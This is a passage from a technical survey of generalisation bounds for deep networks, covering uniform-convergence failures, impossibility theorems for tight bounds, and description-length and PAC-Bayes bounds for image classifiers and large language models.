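They tested the idea on a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Each input is a string of bits, and its label records whether more than half of them are ones. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings made by flipping every bit of a training string. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits each, a new input is almost never one of these flipped strings, so the classifier's error is negligible. But the flipped strings together form an ordinary training set on which the classifier is always wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before.

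The stand-in discards the first k bits of each training string and redraws them at random for every prediction. It can then be wrong on the opposite of a training string only if it redraws the missing bits correctly, or if another training string leads to the same mistake, which is very unlikely. For k = 20, a fifth of each string, the chance of redrawing them correctly is about one in a million. On average, the stand-in's error on new data is the same as the original classifier's, and its training error is barely higher. The theorem of Negrea and colleagues then limits the original classifier's expected gap to about 1.4 points, whereas the bound is vacuous if no bits are discarded.

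The same approach works for linear regression, where the stand-in fits the training data with the noise removed from its labels. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the natural stand-in would be the classifier with w₂ set to zero, but showing that it behaves like the original on new data requires knowing that the noise is Gaussian and spread over many dimensions. In each of these cases, the theorist knew how the data arose when choosing the stand-in. Someone with a network trained on photographs would have to find a suitable stand-in without that knowledge.

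### Bounding only the parameters that training visits

Another response is to let the class itself depend on the data. During training, a network's parameters trace a path through the space of all possible settings, and a bound could cover only the settings on that path. Leroux and colleagues collected results of this kind and found that most have a common form. With probability at least 1 − ζ, the largest gap on the path is, up to constants, at most

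√( (complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the data + ln(1/ζ)) / n )

The complexity term describes the path's geometry. The simplest version is the number of small balls needed to cover the path. Others use the path's fractal dimension, or join the visited points into a tree of the shortest total length and add up powers of the branch lengths. A path whose points form tight clusters scores low on these measures.

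A bound cannot depend on complexity alone. A path might consist of a single function that memorises the training set, and a set with one member has the lowest possible complexity, even though the data determined which member it was. The second term accounts for this dependence on the data, for instance through the total mutual information, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which knowing the training set can raise the probability of a set of paths. When the weights are an exact function of continuous data, as in the linear example, this quantity is infinite. Leroux and colleagues call such terms essentially intractable for the training methods people use on deep networks.

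The newest results in the survey replace the second term with a stability assumption. The assumption is that if J training examples are changed, every point on the old path has a corresponding point on the new one whose loss on any input differs by at most β·J, averaged over the randomness of training. The bound is then β^(1/3) times a factor that grows slowly with the complexity of the path. This removes the intractable term, but the resulting bound can be loose. If β = 1/n and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound for 50,000 examples is more than 5 points before accounting for the path's complexity.

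The assumption is also demanding because it must hold for every possible test input. In the linear example, this version of stability fails on a training example with its noise block negated, the same kind of input that makes uniform convergence fail. At this input, y times the output is about −28 when the original example is in the training set and about 4 when another example replaces it. Replacing one example thus turns a confident mistake into a correct answer, so β cannot shrink as n grows and the bound stays vacuous.

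Leroux and colleagues motivate the whole approach with a stronger claim than Nagarajan and Kolter's paper supports. They say Nagarajan and Kolter proved that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that uniform bounds fail for a linear classifier and for one special kind of infinitely wide network, showed the same failure by experiment for the two spheres, and conjectured that it extends to deep networks in general. They left open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Every classifier in the classes they studied also has a small error on new data, so the failure is not caused by models that memorise the training data and do poorly on new data.

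## Can any bound be tight for every kind of data?

Nagarajan and Kolter showed that one method of proof fails on some very regular data, but a bound proved in another way might still succeed. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that no bound, whatever the method of proof, can stay close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution when the training set is small compared with the variety of labellings the hypothesis class can produce. Letting the bound depend on the algorithm only partly solves this, because an algorithm that learns some kinds of data well may then have no bound that is tight on all of them.

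### Bounds as estimates

A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the new-data error for every pairing of an algorithm with a distribution. Rather than examine bounds one at a time, Gastpar and colleagues studied estimators. An estimator E takes a trained function h and its training set S and returns a guess at the new-data error of h. A hypothesis class is estimable to accuracy ε, with n examples and failure probability δ, if a single E satisfies

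|E(h, S) − new-data error of h| < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, whatever algorithm chose h and whatever distribution S came from. The distribution only has to be realisable, meaning that some function in the class labels every input correctly.

An accurate estimator and a uniformly tight bound are interchangeable. Adding ε to an estimate that is accurate to within ε gives an upper bound that exceeds the true error by at most 2ε, and a bound that is always close to the true error is itself an accurate estimate. So if a class is not estimable, no proof or complexity measure will produce a uniformly tight bound for it. Allowing noisy labels as well would only make estimation harder.

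### Formulas that use only the sample and the trained model

A class with VC dimension d can produce every labelling of some set of d inputs. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if d is large, all examples are drawn uniformly from this set, and the training set has at most d/2 examples, then no estimator is accurate to within about 1/8 for all algorithms and labellings.

Their proof compares a lucky algorithm with an ordinary one. Suppose the set holds 10,000 photographs. Someone labels each "cat" or "dog" by coin toss and draws 5,000 training examples, with repeats allowed, so about 6,065 photographs never appear. The lucky algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and outputs it whenever it fits the sample, so its error is zero. The ordinary algorithm picks at random among the labellings that fit. It correctly labels the photographs in the sample and about half of the others, so its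 error is about 30%.

The estimator has only the training set and the chosen labelling to go on. Under both algorithms, once the training set is fixed, the chosen labelling is equally likely to be any of those that fit, so the two cases look exactly alike. A guess of 15% is wrong by 15 points in both, and any other guess is further off in one of them. (The theorem's figure of 1/8 comes from a simpler calculation, which treats the 5,000 examples as 5,000 different photographs and so puts the ordinary algorithm's error at 25%.)

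Unlike a guess, a bound must not fall below the true error. To be valid for the ordinary algorithm, it must nearly always be at least about 30%. It must then be just as high for the lucky algorithm, whose true error is zero.

Gastpar and colleagues stress that the failures are not confined to one contrived distribution, and put them at 49% or more of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. That figure does not apply to every estimator. In the example, an estimator that always outputs "30%" is accurate for nearly every random pairing of algorithm and labelling, and fails only for the lucky ones. The theorem proves that any estimator accurate for at least half of the lucky pairings must be wrong for roughly half of the random ones.

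Gastpar and colleagues read the theorem as applying to VC, Rademacher, norm and margin bounds, to sharpness measures, and to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. All of these are computed from the hypothesis class, the trained function and the sample. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate the problem for margins with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and labelled by a flat boundary through its centre. An algorithm that favours exactly this boundary has zero error, but a bound that depends on the smallest margin is large because some training points lie very close to the boundary. With 500 points in 1,000 dimensions, the nearest is typically less than 0.0001 away.

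### Formulas that also use the algorithm

The lucky algorithm is a problem only when the estimator doesn't use information about the algorithm. If we know that an algorithm always outputs the same function, then by Hoeffding's inequality the function's training error is an accurate estimate of its error on new data. Similarly, sharpness might predict generalisation well for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent but not for those trained by other algorithms. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also considered estimators that use a complete description of the algorithm.

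Their theorem for this case divides a collection of distributions into a favoured group, which the algorithm learns well, and a remaining group. It has two conditions:

- The collection as a whole is too varied to learn. For a distribution picked at random from it, every algorithm has an error of at least α with probability at least β.
- Samples from the two groups are hard to tell apart. The exact condition is that the total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, is at most 1 − γ.

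Suppose the algorithm's error on the favoured group is below ε, except with probability δ. Then every estimator misses the true error by at least (α − ε)/2 in some fraction of cases. When the two groups are the same size, this fraction is at least γ/2 + β − δ − 1/2.

The proof pairs samples from the two groups so that, with probability γ, they are identical. The algorithm then behaves identically on both, but often its error is below ε if the sample came from the favoured group and above α if it came from the other. The estimator must give the same number in both cases, so it is then off by at least (α − ε)/2 in one of them. If α is 50%, this minimum is 25 points for a perfect learner (ε = 0) and 15 points for a learner with 20% error.

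Gastpar and colleagues summarise this by saying that "an algorithm cannot perform well and be certain of it when it does". This is true only where both conditions hold. A bad learner's error can also be hard to estimate. For example, reversing all the predictions of a good learner for a two-class problem produces a bad learner whose error is just as hard to estimate.

### A worked example with parities

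A parity function takes a fixed subset of the bits in a string and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions have different outputs on exactly half of all strings.

In a small example, the inputs are three-bit strings, all equally likely. The training set contains 110 with label 1 and 101 with label 0. Exactly two parity functions fit both examples, one that outputs the second bit and one that outputs 1 when the first and third bits differ. They agree on 000, 011, 101 and 110 and disagree on the other four strings.

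An algorithm that prefers parities that ignore the first bit outputs the second bit. If the true rule also ignores the first bit, the algorithm has found it and its error is 0. If the true rule compares the first and third bits, the error is 1/2. The training set, the algorithm and its output are the same in both cases, so any given estimator must return the same estimate for both. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 1/4, which is off by 1/4 either way.

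Someone who knows from another source that the first bit never matters can correctly report an error of zero. They are relying on an assumption about which parities occur, and the two training examples cannot confirm it.

The same doubt applies to longer strings. Gastpar and colleagues considered strings of d bits and up to d − 1 training examples. They proved that for every algorithm with this kind of preference, any estimator is off from the true error by at least 1/4 with probability at least 14%. For algorithms that make no random choices, that probability is at least 32% when there are six or more examples.

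The effect is stronger with more labels. Replacing the odd-or-even rule with weighted sums modulo 11 gives eleven possible labels, so a wrong function errs on 10/11 of the inputs, or about 91%. Any estimator is off by about 45 percentage points with probability above 40%. Choosing between 0 and 91% at random would be wrong half the time, so even a complete description of the algorithm helps very little.

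Gastpar and colleagues point out that a simple fully connected network can represent every parity, and that stochastic gradient descent provably learns a suitable subset of them on some specially designed networks. Still, parities are an extreme case, because changing any one of the relevant bits reverses the label. Labels of photographs are much less sensitive, since a small change to one pixel almost never changes the correct label from "cat" to "dog".

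### Which algorithms do have tight bounds?

The theorem about favoured groups relies on a distance between samples that can be hard to work out for a given algorithm. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, looked for conditions that refer more directly to the algorithm's preferences. They represent a preference as a set F of functions. An algorithm is F-interpolating if it outputs a function in F that fits the training set whenever one exists. They call F nearly orthogonal if any two of its functions disagree on about half of the inputs, as parities do.

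Gastpar and colleagues proved two lower bounds for such algorithms in classification with two labels. The bounds measure failure on average over a collection of distributions, and the estimator may depend on both the algorithm and the collection.

| Condition | Size of the miss | Probability of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| The class has a large VC dimension d, n is at most √d/10, and the algorithm interpolates a suitably chosen F | at least 1/4 | at least 1/6 |
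| The algorithm interpolates a nearly orthogonal F with about 2^n functions | at least about 1/4 | at least 0.16 |

The second row uses 2^n because each training example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong functions in F, so after n examples about one still fits, on average. Around this size, it is most uncertain whether the algorithm will choose the true function or a wrong one. If F were much smaller, the sample would usually identify the true function, so an estimate of 0 would be safe. If F were much larger, the algorithm would nearly always choose a wrong function, so an estimate of 1/2 would be safe.

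The sample-size condition in the first row is strict. A class of VC dimension one million meets it only with 100 examples or fewer, whereas the 2023 theorem for estimators that ignore the algorithm allows 500,000. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the VC dimension would have to be at least 250 billion, which is probably far more than that of the small networks in the random-label experiments. Gastpar and colleagues say it is an open question what happens for sample sizes between √d and d.

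Their positive result is that a tight bound exists for an algorithm that is sufficiently stable on the given collection of distributions, meaning that removing several training examples hardly changes the loss. This suggests estimating the model's error by setting aside some of the training examples, training on the rest, and testing the resulting model on the examples set aside. If the algorithm is stable, this model has nearly the same error as the one trained on all the examples, so the test result applies to both.

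The parity algorithm lacks this stability. Suppose the true rule outputs the second bit and someone removes the example 101 from the training set. The parity of the second and third bits, which also ignores the first bit, then fits the remaining examples too. If the algorithm chooses it, the error rises from 0 to 1/2.

This condition concerns only the distributions in the collection, so an algorithm can meet it on one kind of data and fail it on another. The uniform stability of Hardt, Recht and Singer, by contrast, is a worst case over all datasets.

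Gastpar and colleagues also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss, which is roughly how much the true error still varies among the distributions in the collection once the training set is known. In the three-bit example, the true error is 0 or 1/2. If the two rules are equally likely, its variance is 1/16 and its standard deviation is 1/4, the same as the unavoidable miss. When the variance is close to zero, the average of the possible errors is an accurate estimate of the true error.

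Restricting the data can sometimes be enough for a tight bound, even if the algorithm is not stable. Suppose that all the distributions in a collection share one known distribution of inputs, and that some method learns every one of them accurately. An estimator can then run this method on the same training set, use its output in place of the true rule, and calculate how often the algorithm's output would disagree with it on new data. The estimator needs the known input distribution for this calculation. The result is a tight bound for every algorithm, including bad ones. Gastpar and colleagues stress that having an accurate learner for a collection does not by itself guarantee a tight bound for every algorithm.

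### How far the theorems reach

The 2023 paper defines "overparameterised" without mentioning parameters. A setting consists of a class, a sample size and a collection of distributions, and it is overparameterised if no algorithm can learn the collection from that many examples. Gastpar and colleagues avoid parameter counts because a stack of layers that only multiply by matrices can have far more parameters than a single such layer and still represent the same functions. They also argue that their definition covers the usual ones, since a class whose VC dimension is much larger than the sample size always has some collection of distributions that no algorithm can learn from that many examples.

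But that collection contains every labelling of a set of inputs, and nearly all of those labellings look random. If the collection includes only photographs labelled as people would label them, large networks do learn it, and the setting may no longer be overparameterised in this sense. Whether the theorems apply to a network therefore depends on which datasets the bound must cover, however many parameters the network has.

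For the same reason, the failure rates cannot be assumed to hold for the datasets people actually use. Gastpar and colleagues call their setting simple because the inputs could be ordinary images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with half of them used for training. But the labels are arbitrary, so, as with the no-free-lunch theorem, a failure on half of all cases is mostly a failure on random labels.

The theorems also concern only tightness, so they do not make any published bound invalid. Gastpar and colleagues say explicitly that the theorems do not show any particular bound to be loose for a particular network on particular data. The theorems do offer a partial explanation for why Jiang and colleagues found almost all existing bounds to be vacuous, since a bound without assumptions has to allow for the bad cases too.

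These theorems don't rule out using a held-out test set, because it supplies information that their estimator lacks. In the three-bit example, each new labelled string has an even chance of being one on which the two parities disagree, so ten of them would fail to distinguish the parities only once in 1,024 times. If the ten come out of the training set, however, the algorithm has less to learn from. When it needs all n examples to single out one of its preferred parities, holding back ten leaves at least 1,024 of those parities that fit the remaining examples. On image datasets, removing a few thousand training examples usually reduces accuracy only slightly, so practitioners can hold out enough data to measure a model's accuracy and still train it well.

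These results are broader than Nagarajan and Kolter's, covering bounds of every form, many algorithms and any network design. But they need a collection of distributions, while Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example uses a single fixed one, and a theorist who knows that distribution can calculate the error directly. In the conference version of their 2023 paper, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) call the two sets of results "technically incomparable" but maintain that their own are stronger in important ways.

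They also accept that their theorems can be read in other ways. Someone could argue that their definition of overparameterised does not fit the cases of interest, or that particular published bounds do depend on the algorithm or the distribution. Someone could also deny that uniform tightness matters, because it is easy to compare a bound with a network's measured error in any case one cares about. This last objection is strong if the bound is meant to certify one trained network, but weaker if it is meant to explain in advance when networks will generalise, because a comparison made after training does not identify the property of the data that made the bound small.

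Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to obtain uniformly tight bounds in overparameterised settings. A theorist can name the distributions on which the bound is meant to be tight, or assume the algorithm has a property that implies it cannot learn any favoured group of the kind their theorem describes. They recommend that every new bound for these settings state either the distributions or the assumption. The assumption is hard to check for a neural network, and it is false for the specially designed networks that learn parities.

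## Can a bound hold for all data yet be strong only on structured data?

Gastpar and colleagues ruled out bounds that are close to the true error everywhere. Their theorems still allow data-dependent bounds that hold for every distribution but are small only when training can find a simple model that fits the data.

### Lucky samples

John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony set out this idea in 1998, in *Structural Risk Minimization over Data-Dependent Hierarchies*. Before seeing any data, the theorist chooses a luckiness function, which scores how simple a classifier looks on a given sample. The user computes this score after training, and a higher score gives a smaller bound. When the score is low, the bound still holds but is too large to be useful.

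The main example was the margin of a flat boundary. In a million dimensions, flat boundaries have a VC dimension of about a million, so the VC bound is vacuous without millions of examples. But suppose every input lies within distance 1 of the origin, and the learned boundary separates the classes and stays at least 0.1 from every training example. Then, up to constants and logarithms, the margin bound is as small as it would be for a class of VC dimension (1/0.1)² = 100. The bound does not require a wide margin to be assumed in advance, because the margin can be measured on the training set.

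### Weighting models by the length of their description

The finite-class bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all candidate models. We can also divide it unequally, giving simple models a larger share and therefore a tighter limit. This is a form of the nonuniform learning that Chan's critic on LessWrong had in mind, with description length as the measure of complexity.

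Before seeing the data, we choose a code that gives each model h its own string of L(h) bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as ones and zeros, the chance that the sequence begins with the string for h is 2^(−L(h)). The sequence cannot begin with the strings of two different models, so these chances add up to at most 1.

Give model h the share δ·2^(−L(h)). Setting the limit from Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−2nε²), equal to this share and solving for ε gives each model its own limit on the gap. By the union bound, the chance that any model exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

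generalisation gap of h ≤ √( (L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The number of candidates no longer appears in the bound, so the class can be infinite, as long as every model in it has a finite description.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to compute the bound for a model trained by any method. The calculation uses the model's training error and takes the size of its stored file, with a small correction, as the description length. The ideal description length would be the model's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute this in general, but the size of any actual file gives an upper limit on it. The bound holds even if the code does not reflect how the data arose, though a poor choice of code makes the bound large.

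### An example with 50,000 labels

With 50,000 training images in ten classes and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap to about 0.19 for a model with a description of 5,000 bits. If the model also fits the training set perfectly, its error on new images is at most 19%, compared with 90% for guessing.

If the labels are instead random, any given model matches all of them with probability 10^(−50,000), or about 2^(−166,096). At most 2^L models have descriptions of L bits or fewer, so the chance that any model with a description shorter than 166,076 bits fits every label is at most 2^(−20), about one in a million. A model that memorises the labels therefore almost certainly needs about 166,000 bits or more, which makes the bound at least 1.07 and so vacuous.

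Memorising only some of the labels doesn't lower the bound. A model that stores a tenth of them and guesses the rest has a training error of 0.81 and needs about 16,600 bits. Its generalisation gap is then bounded by 0.34, which gives a bound of 1.15 on its test error. A model that stores nothing has a bound of about 0.9, the error rate of guessing, and no valid bound could be lower.

The description-length bound can be small only if the labels are compressible, given the images, in a code chosen beforehand. If a 5,000-bit model fits all the true labels, anyone who has the images can reconstruct the labels from those 5,000 bits instead of 166,000. With 50,000 images, a model that makes no training errors must fit into about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, for its bound to be better than guessing. The bound can also be large for an accurate model, if the rule it has learned has no short description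 in the chosen code.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this argument from single models to probability distributions over models. The theorist fixes a distribution P, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training then produces another distribution Q, called the posterior, and the classifier draws a fresh model from Q for each prediction. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use in *Bound to Disagree*, with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

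average new-data error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Both averages are over models drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same models. It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q concentrates on models with very low probability under P. If Q puts all its probability on a single model h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), and the prior P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) gives nearly the description-length bound.

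Spreading Q over many models can reduce the divergence. Suppose a weight has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely under the prior. Specifying one of them takes 10 bits. If the network works equally well with any of 256 of these values, Q can be uniform over them, and the divergence is log₂(1,024/256) = 2 bits. This is why PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter for networks whose training error hardly changes when the weights do, the property that sharpness measures are meant to capture. But two bits for each of a million weights would still be far too many for 50,000 examples, so a useful bound requires most weights to add almost nothing to the divergence.

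The prior, like the code in the description-length bound, must not depend on the examples used to measure the training error, but it does not have to be a correct belief about the data.

### Bounds for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of parameters trained on only tens of thousands of examples. They started from a network trained by stochastic gradient descent and searched for a distribution around it that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. The bound was 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST, where guessing gives 50% error. Wilson notes that their bound was vacuous on randomly labelled MNIST.

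A year later, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) compressed an ImageNet classifier to 358 kilobytes. This gave an upper bound of 96.5% on its error rate, compared with 99.9% error for guessing. They described their bounds as "far from tight".

The largest improvement came from Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained a network that was easy to describe, rather than compressing a finished one. Its weights have the form θ₀ + Pw, where the random starting weights θ₀ and the random matrix P are fixed in advance, and training adjusts only the short list of numbers w. They then rounded these numbers to a few levels, also learned during training, and encoded the result with fewer bits for the more common levels. A longer list w lowers the training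 error but lengthens the description, so they chose the length that gave the smallest bound.

Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. The table gives their upper limits on error, at 95% confidence, for three kinds of prior.

| Dataset | Guessing | Prior fixed without data | Prior from another dataset | Prior from part of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
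| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The results in the last column look the most impressive but explain the least. To obtain them, the experimenters trained a network on one part of the training set, chose a prior that favoured models close to it, and computed the bound on the remaining examples. This is legitimate because the prior does not depend on those examples. But Lotfi and colleagues found that the network hardly changed in the second stage, so nearly all the learning happened while they were fitting the prior. Computing the bound then amounts to testing a trained network on held-out data, which certifies the network's accuracy but does not show what made the data learnable.

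### What happens when the structure is destroyed

Lotfi and colleagues also computed bounds on damaged versions of CIFAR-10. They used a convolutional network, whose filters slide across the image, and a multilayer perceptron, each with 500,000 parameters. When they shuffled the labels, every bound was 100%, however many numbers they allowed in w. The networks could not fit the labels when w was short, and once w was long enough to fit them, the compressed network was larger than the training data.

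Shuffling the pixels made the convolutional network much less compressible. Its bound had been better than the perceptron's on intact images, but was worse on shuffled ones. The perceptron's bound did not get worse, because its layers make no use of which pixels are neighbours. A regularity in the data therefore makes the bound smaller only if it gives the trained network a shorter description, which depends on the network and the code.

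Some PAC-Bayes measures do not reflect even large differences between datasets. *Position* reports that one of the most highly regarded, which uses a prior over weights, gave almost the same values for a 50-layer network on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the network's error differed greatly across the three datasets.

A bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed in 2020 did much better in the same tests. It depends on the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights fits all the training labels. If this probability is 2^(−5,000), the bound treats the fit as a 5,000-bit description. With 10,000 images and two classes, the probabilities of all 2^10,000 possible labellings add up to 1, so their average is 2^(−10,000). Most random labellings can't have a probability much above that. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty and rose steadily as the experimenters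 corrupted more labels. But it treats the network as infinitely wide, so it cannot reflect features that a finite network learns during training.

### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, giving every token equal probability results in a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

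The description-length bound cannot be applied directly to language models, for two reasons. The loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Neighbouring tokens are also not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into every prediction, and they treated whole documents, or sequences of fixed length, as the independent examples.

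Compressed versions of GPT-2 were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens. Treating sequences as the examples gave a bound of 12.09 bits per token, which corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 1 in 4,400, compared with 1 in 50,257 for random guessing. The bound on the share of tokens predicted wrongly was 96.17%. Bounds remained non-vacuous for models with more than 800 million parameters, and larger models had better bounds. But the models were compressed so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text.

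*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, counts every token as an example. For a fixed model, the difference between the actual and the expected loss at each position averages zero given the preceding text. This is enough for a version of Hoeffding's inequality that does not need independent tokens. The researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, Meta's model with 70 billion parameters, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. They used publicly available versions with weights rounded to between two and four bits. At two bits per weight, the largest model takes 140 billion bits, or about one bit for every nine tokens.

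The guarantee limits the average loss on new next tokens drawn after each passage in the training text, but it does not cover new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many passages have a wide range of plausible continuations, so a model can't do well just by remembering the one it saw. In a comparison of GPT-2 models, an estimate of the quantity in the bound had a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks.

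Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models with the mix of size and data that makes best use of a given amount of computing, roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Their theorem also concerns passages in the training text. Measuring loss in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits, it states that

expected loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C

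V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. C is the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, apart from a tiny term for the confidence level. In this kind of training, the number of parameters per token is roughly constant. The bound improves with size because the loss varies less in larger models and rounding their weights does less damage.

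At four bits per parameter, however, C stays at about 0.14 nats however large the model is. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to make it fall. Their code, published in July 2026, describes how to repeat the model's training instead of listing its weights:

1. The model to be described, called the student, generates many candidate batches of text from its current predictions.
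2. A second model, the teacher, which learns from real text, determines which candidate to keep. The selection rule makes the kept text follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records only the number of the selected candidate. The student trains on that candidate, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the student's starting weights, the random seed and the recorded numbers can rebuild the trained student without the teacher. Each step adds about as many bits to the code as the divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions, so steps where the predictions nearly match add very little. Producing the code would take impractically long, but the bound depends only on the code's length, which Qiu and colleagues calculated without producing it.

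They tested the method on OpenWebText split into single characters, where guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats. With 2 billion training tokens, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. When they trained the largest of these models on about 20 tokens per parameter, the certified gap was 0.26 nats. By the same theorem, describing the model with four bits per parameter would give a gap of at least 1.16 nats, even if rounding the weights did not increase the loss.

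The same method gave a useless bound when the student was trained on meaningless text. After one pass through 5 billion tokens of uniformly random strings, the student's description was short because there was almost nothing to learn, but its training loss stayed near the level of guessing. A short description makes the bound small only if the model also predicts the training data well. With repeated training on 100 million tokens of real text, the training loss kept falling over many passes, but the description grew so much that the bound was best after about one pass.

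### Do these bounds explain generalisation?

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The argument relies on what Wilson calls soft inductive biases. A soft bias keeps every function in the class available but prefers the simpler of those that fit the data equally well, whereas a hard bias excludes some functions from the class.

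Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms, trained with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. If the data lies on a straight line, the polynomial uses only its lowest terms and predicts well. If the data is noise, the polynomial uses the higher terms and can fit every point. So this simple model, like the networks in the random-label experiments, can memorise noise and still generalise from structured data. The Rademacher bound is vacuous in both cases, but a description-length bound can be small for the line and large for the noise. The description-length bound therefore passes the test proposed in the 2021 reissue of the random-label paper.

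Critics accept that the bounds are valid but doubt how much they explain. One objection is that many bounds apply to a compressed or randomised model instead of the network people use. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds cover large language models without drastic compression. This is true of the rounded LLaMA2 models, but the bound from requential coding applies only to the student, which learned from generated text, and not to the teacher, which learned from real text.

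The compressed image classifiers are also much less accurate. *Position* found that the compressed networks' training error made up much of the 2022 bounds for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. A rough calculation suggests the same for ImageNet. For a network of 46.3 kilobytes, the size Lotfi and colleagues report, and 1.28 million images, the description-length formula limits the gap between training and test error to about 32 points. The remaining 60 points or so of the 93.5% bound must then be training error. By contrast, the Inception network in the random-label experiments fitted most of ImageNet's true labels.

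*Position* also criticises the description length for staying almost flat as the training set grew. That alone is a weaker objection, since a fixed rule takes the same number of bits to describe however many examples illustrate it. A more serious problem is that the length was also flat on both datasets while the compressed network's training error rose, because the bound then reflects the compression more than how the original network learned.

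Another objection concerns priors fitted on part of the data. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 error (last column of the table above) as evidence that the bounds can be tight, but it relies on such a prior. Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, argued in 2022 that bounds of this kind do not explain generalisation. With a prior fixed without data, the bound is 58.2%, although an ordinary network can reach an error of about 6%. The simplicity that these researchers have been able to measure therefore accounts for only part of the network's accuracy.

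Researchers disagree most deeply about why training finds compressible models. A description-length bound is valid however the model was found, even by luck, so it doesn't answer this question. Wilson proposes that simple solutions occupy far more of the parameter space than complicated ones that fit equally well, so almost any search finds them. In support, Wilson cites experiments in which networks generalised competitively when their weights were drawn at random until the training loss was low. The bounds also depend little on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. On MNIST, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 11.55% with it and 11.20% when every step used the full training set. For one network on CIFAR-10, the corresponding bounds were 74.68% and 75.3%.

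Wilson calls it an open question why larger models should have a stronger bias towards simplicity, and the early evidence was mixed. The 2022 image bounds were better for networks with fewer parameters, even though larger networks usually generalise better. The language-model bounds of 2023 and 2026, however, improve with model size. Lotfi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that compressibility implies generalisation, but said they were not claiming that generalisation implies compressibility.

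### Certifying the original network

Bazinet and colleagues avoid the first objection by transferring a guarantee from a simpler model to the original network. Negrea and colleagues had used a stand-in in a similar way, but they derived its behaviour from knowledge of the data's distribution, whereas Bazinet and colleagues measure it. If the original network misclassifies an image, then either the surrogate misclassifies it too or the two models disagree. Therefore

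error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

A description-length or PAC-Bayes bound limits the surrogate's error. Fresh, unlabelled images give an estimate of how often the surrogate and the original network disagree, by the same reasoning that applies to a test set. Neither step restricts how the original network is designed or trained.

They tested the method on an 18-layer network with 5.84% test error on CIFAR-10. A norm-based bound for this network exceeded 10^21 percent. The new bounds, which hold with 99% confidence, depended strongly on the surrogate.

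| Surrogate | Bound on the original network's error |
|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset of the examples | 17.36% |
| Randomised network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 28.13% |
| Compressed network with a description-length bound | 35.06% |
| Network trained on examples chosen one after another during training | 57.13% |
| Network trained on the best subset chosen by other selection methods | 81.72% |

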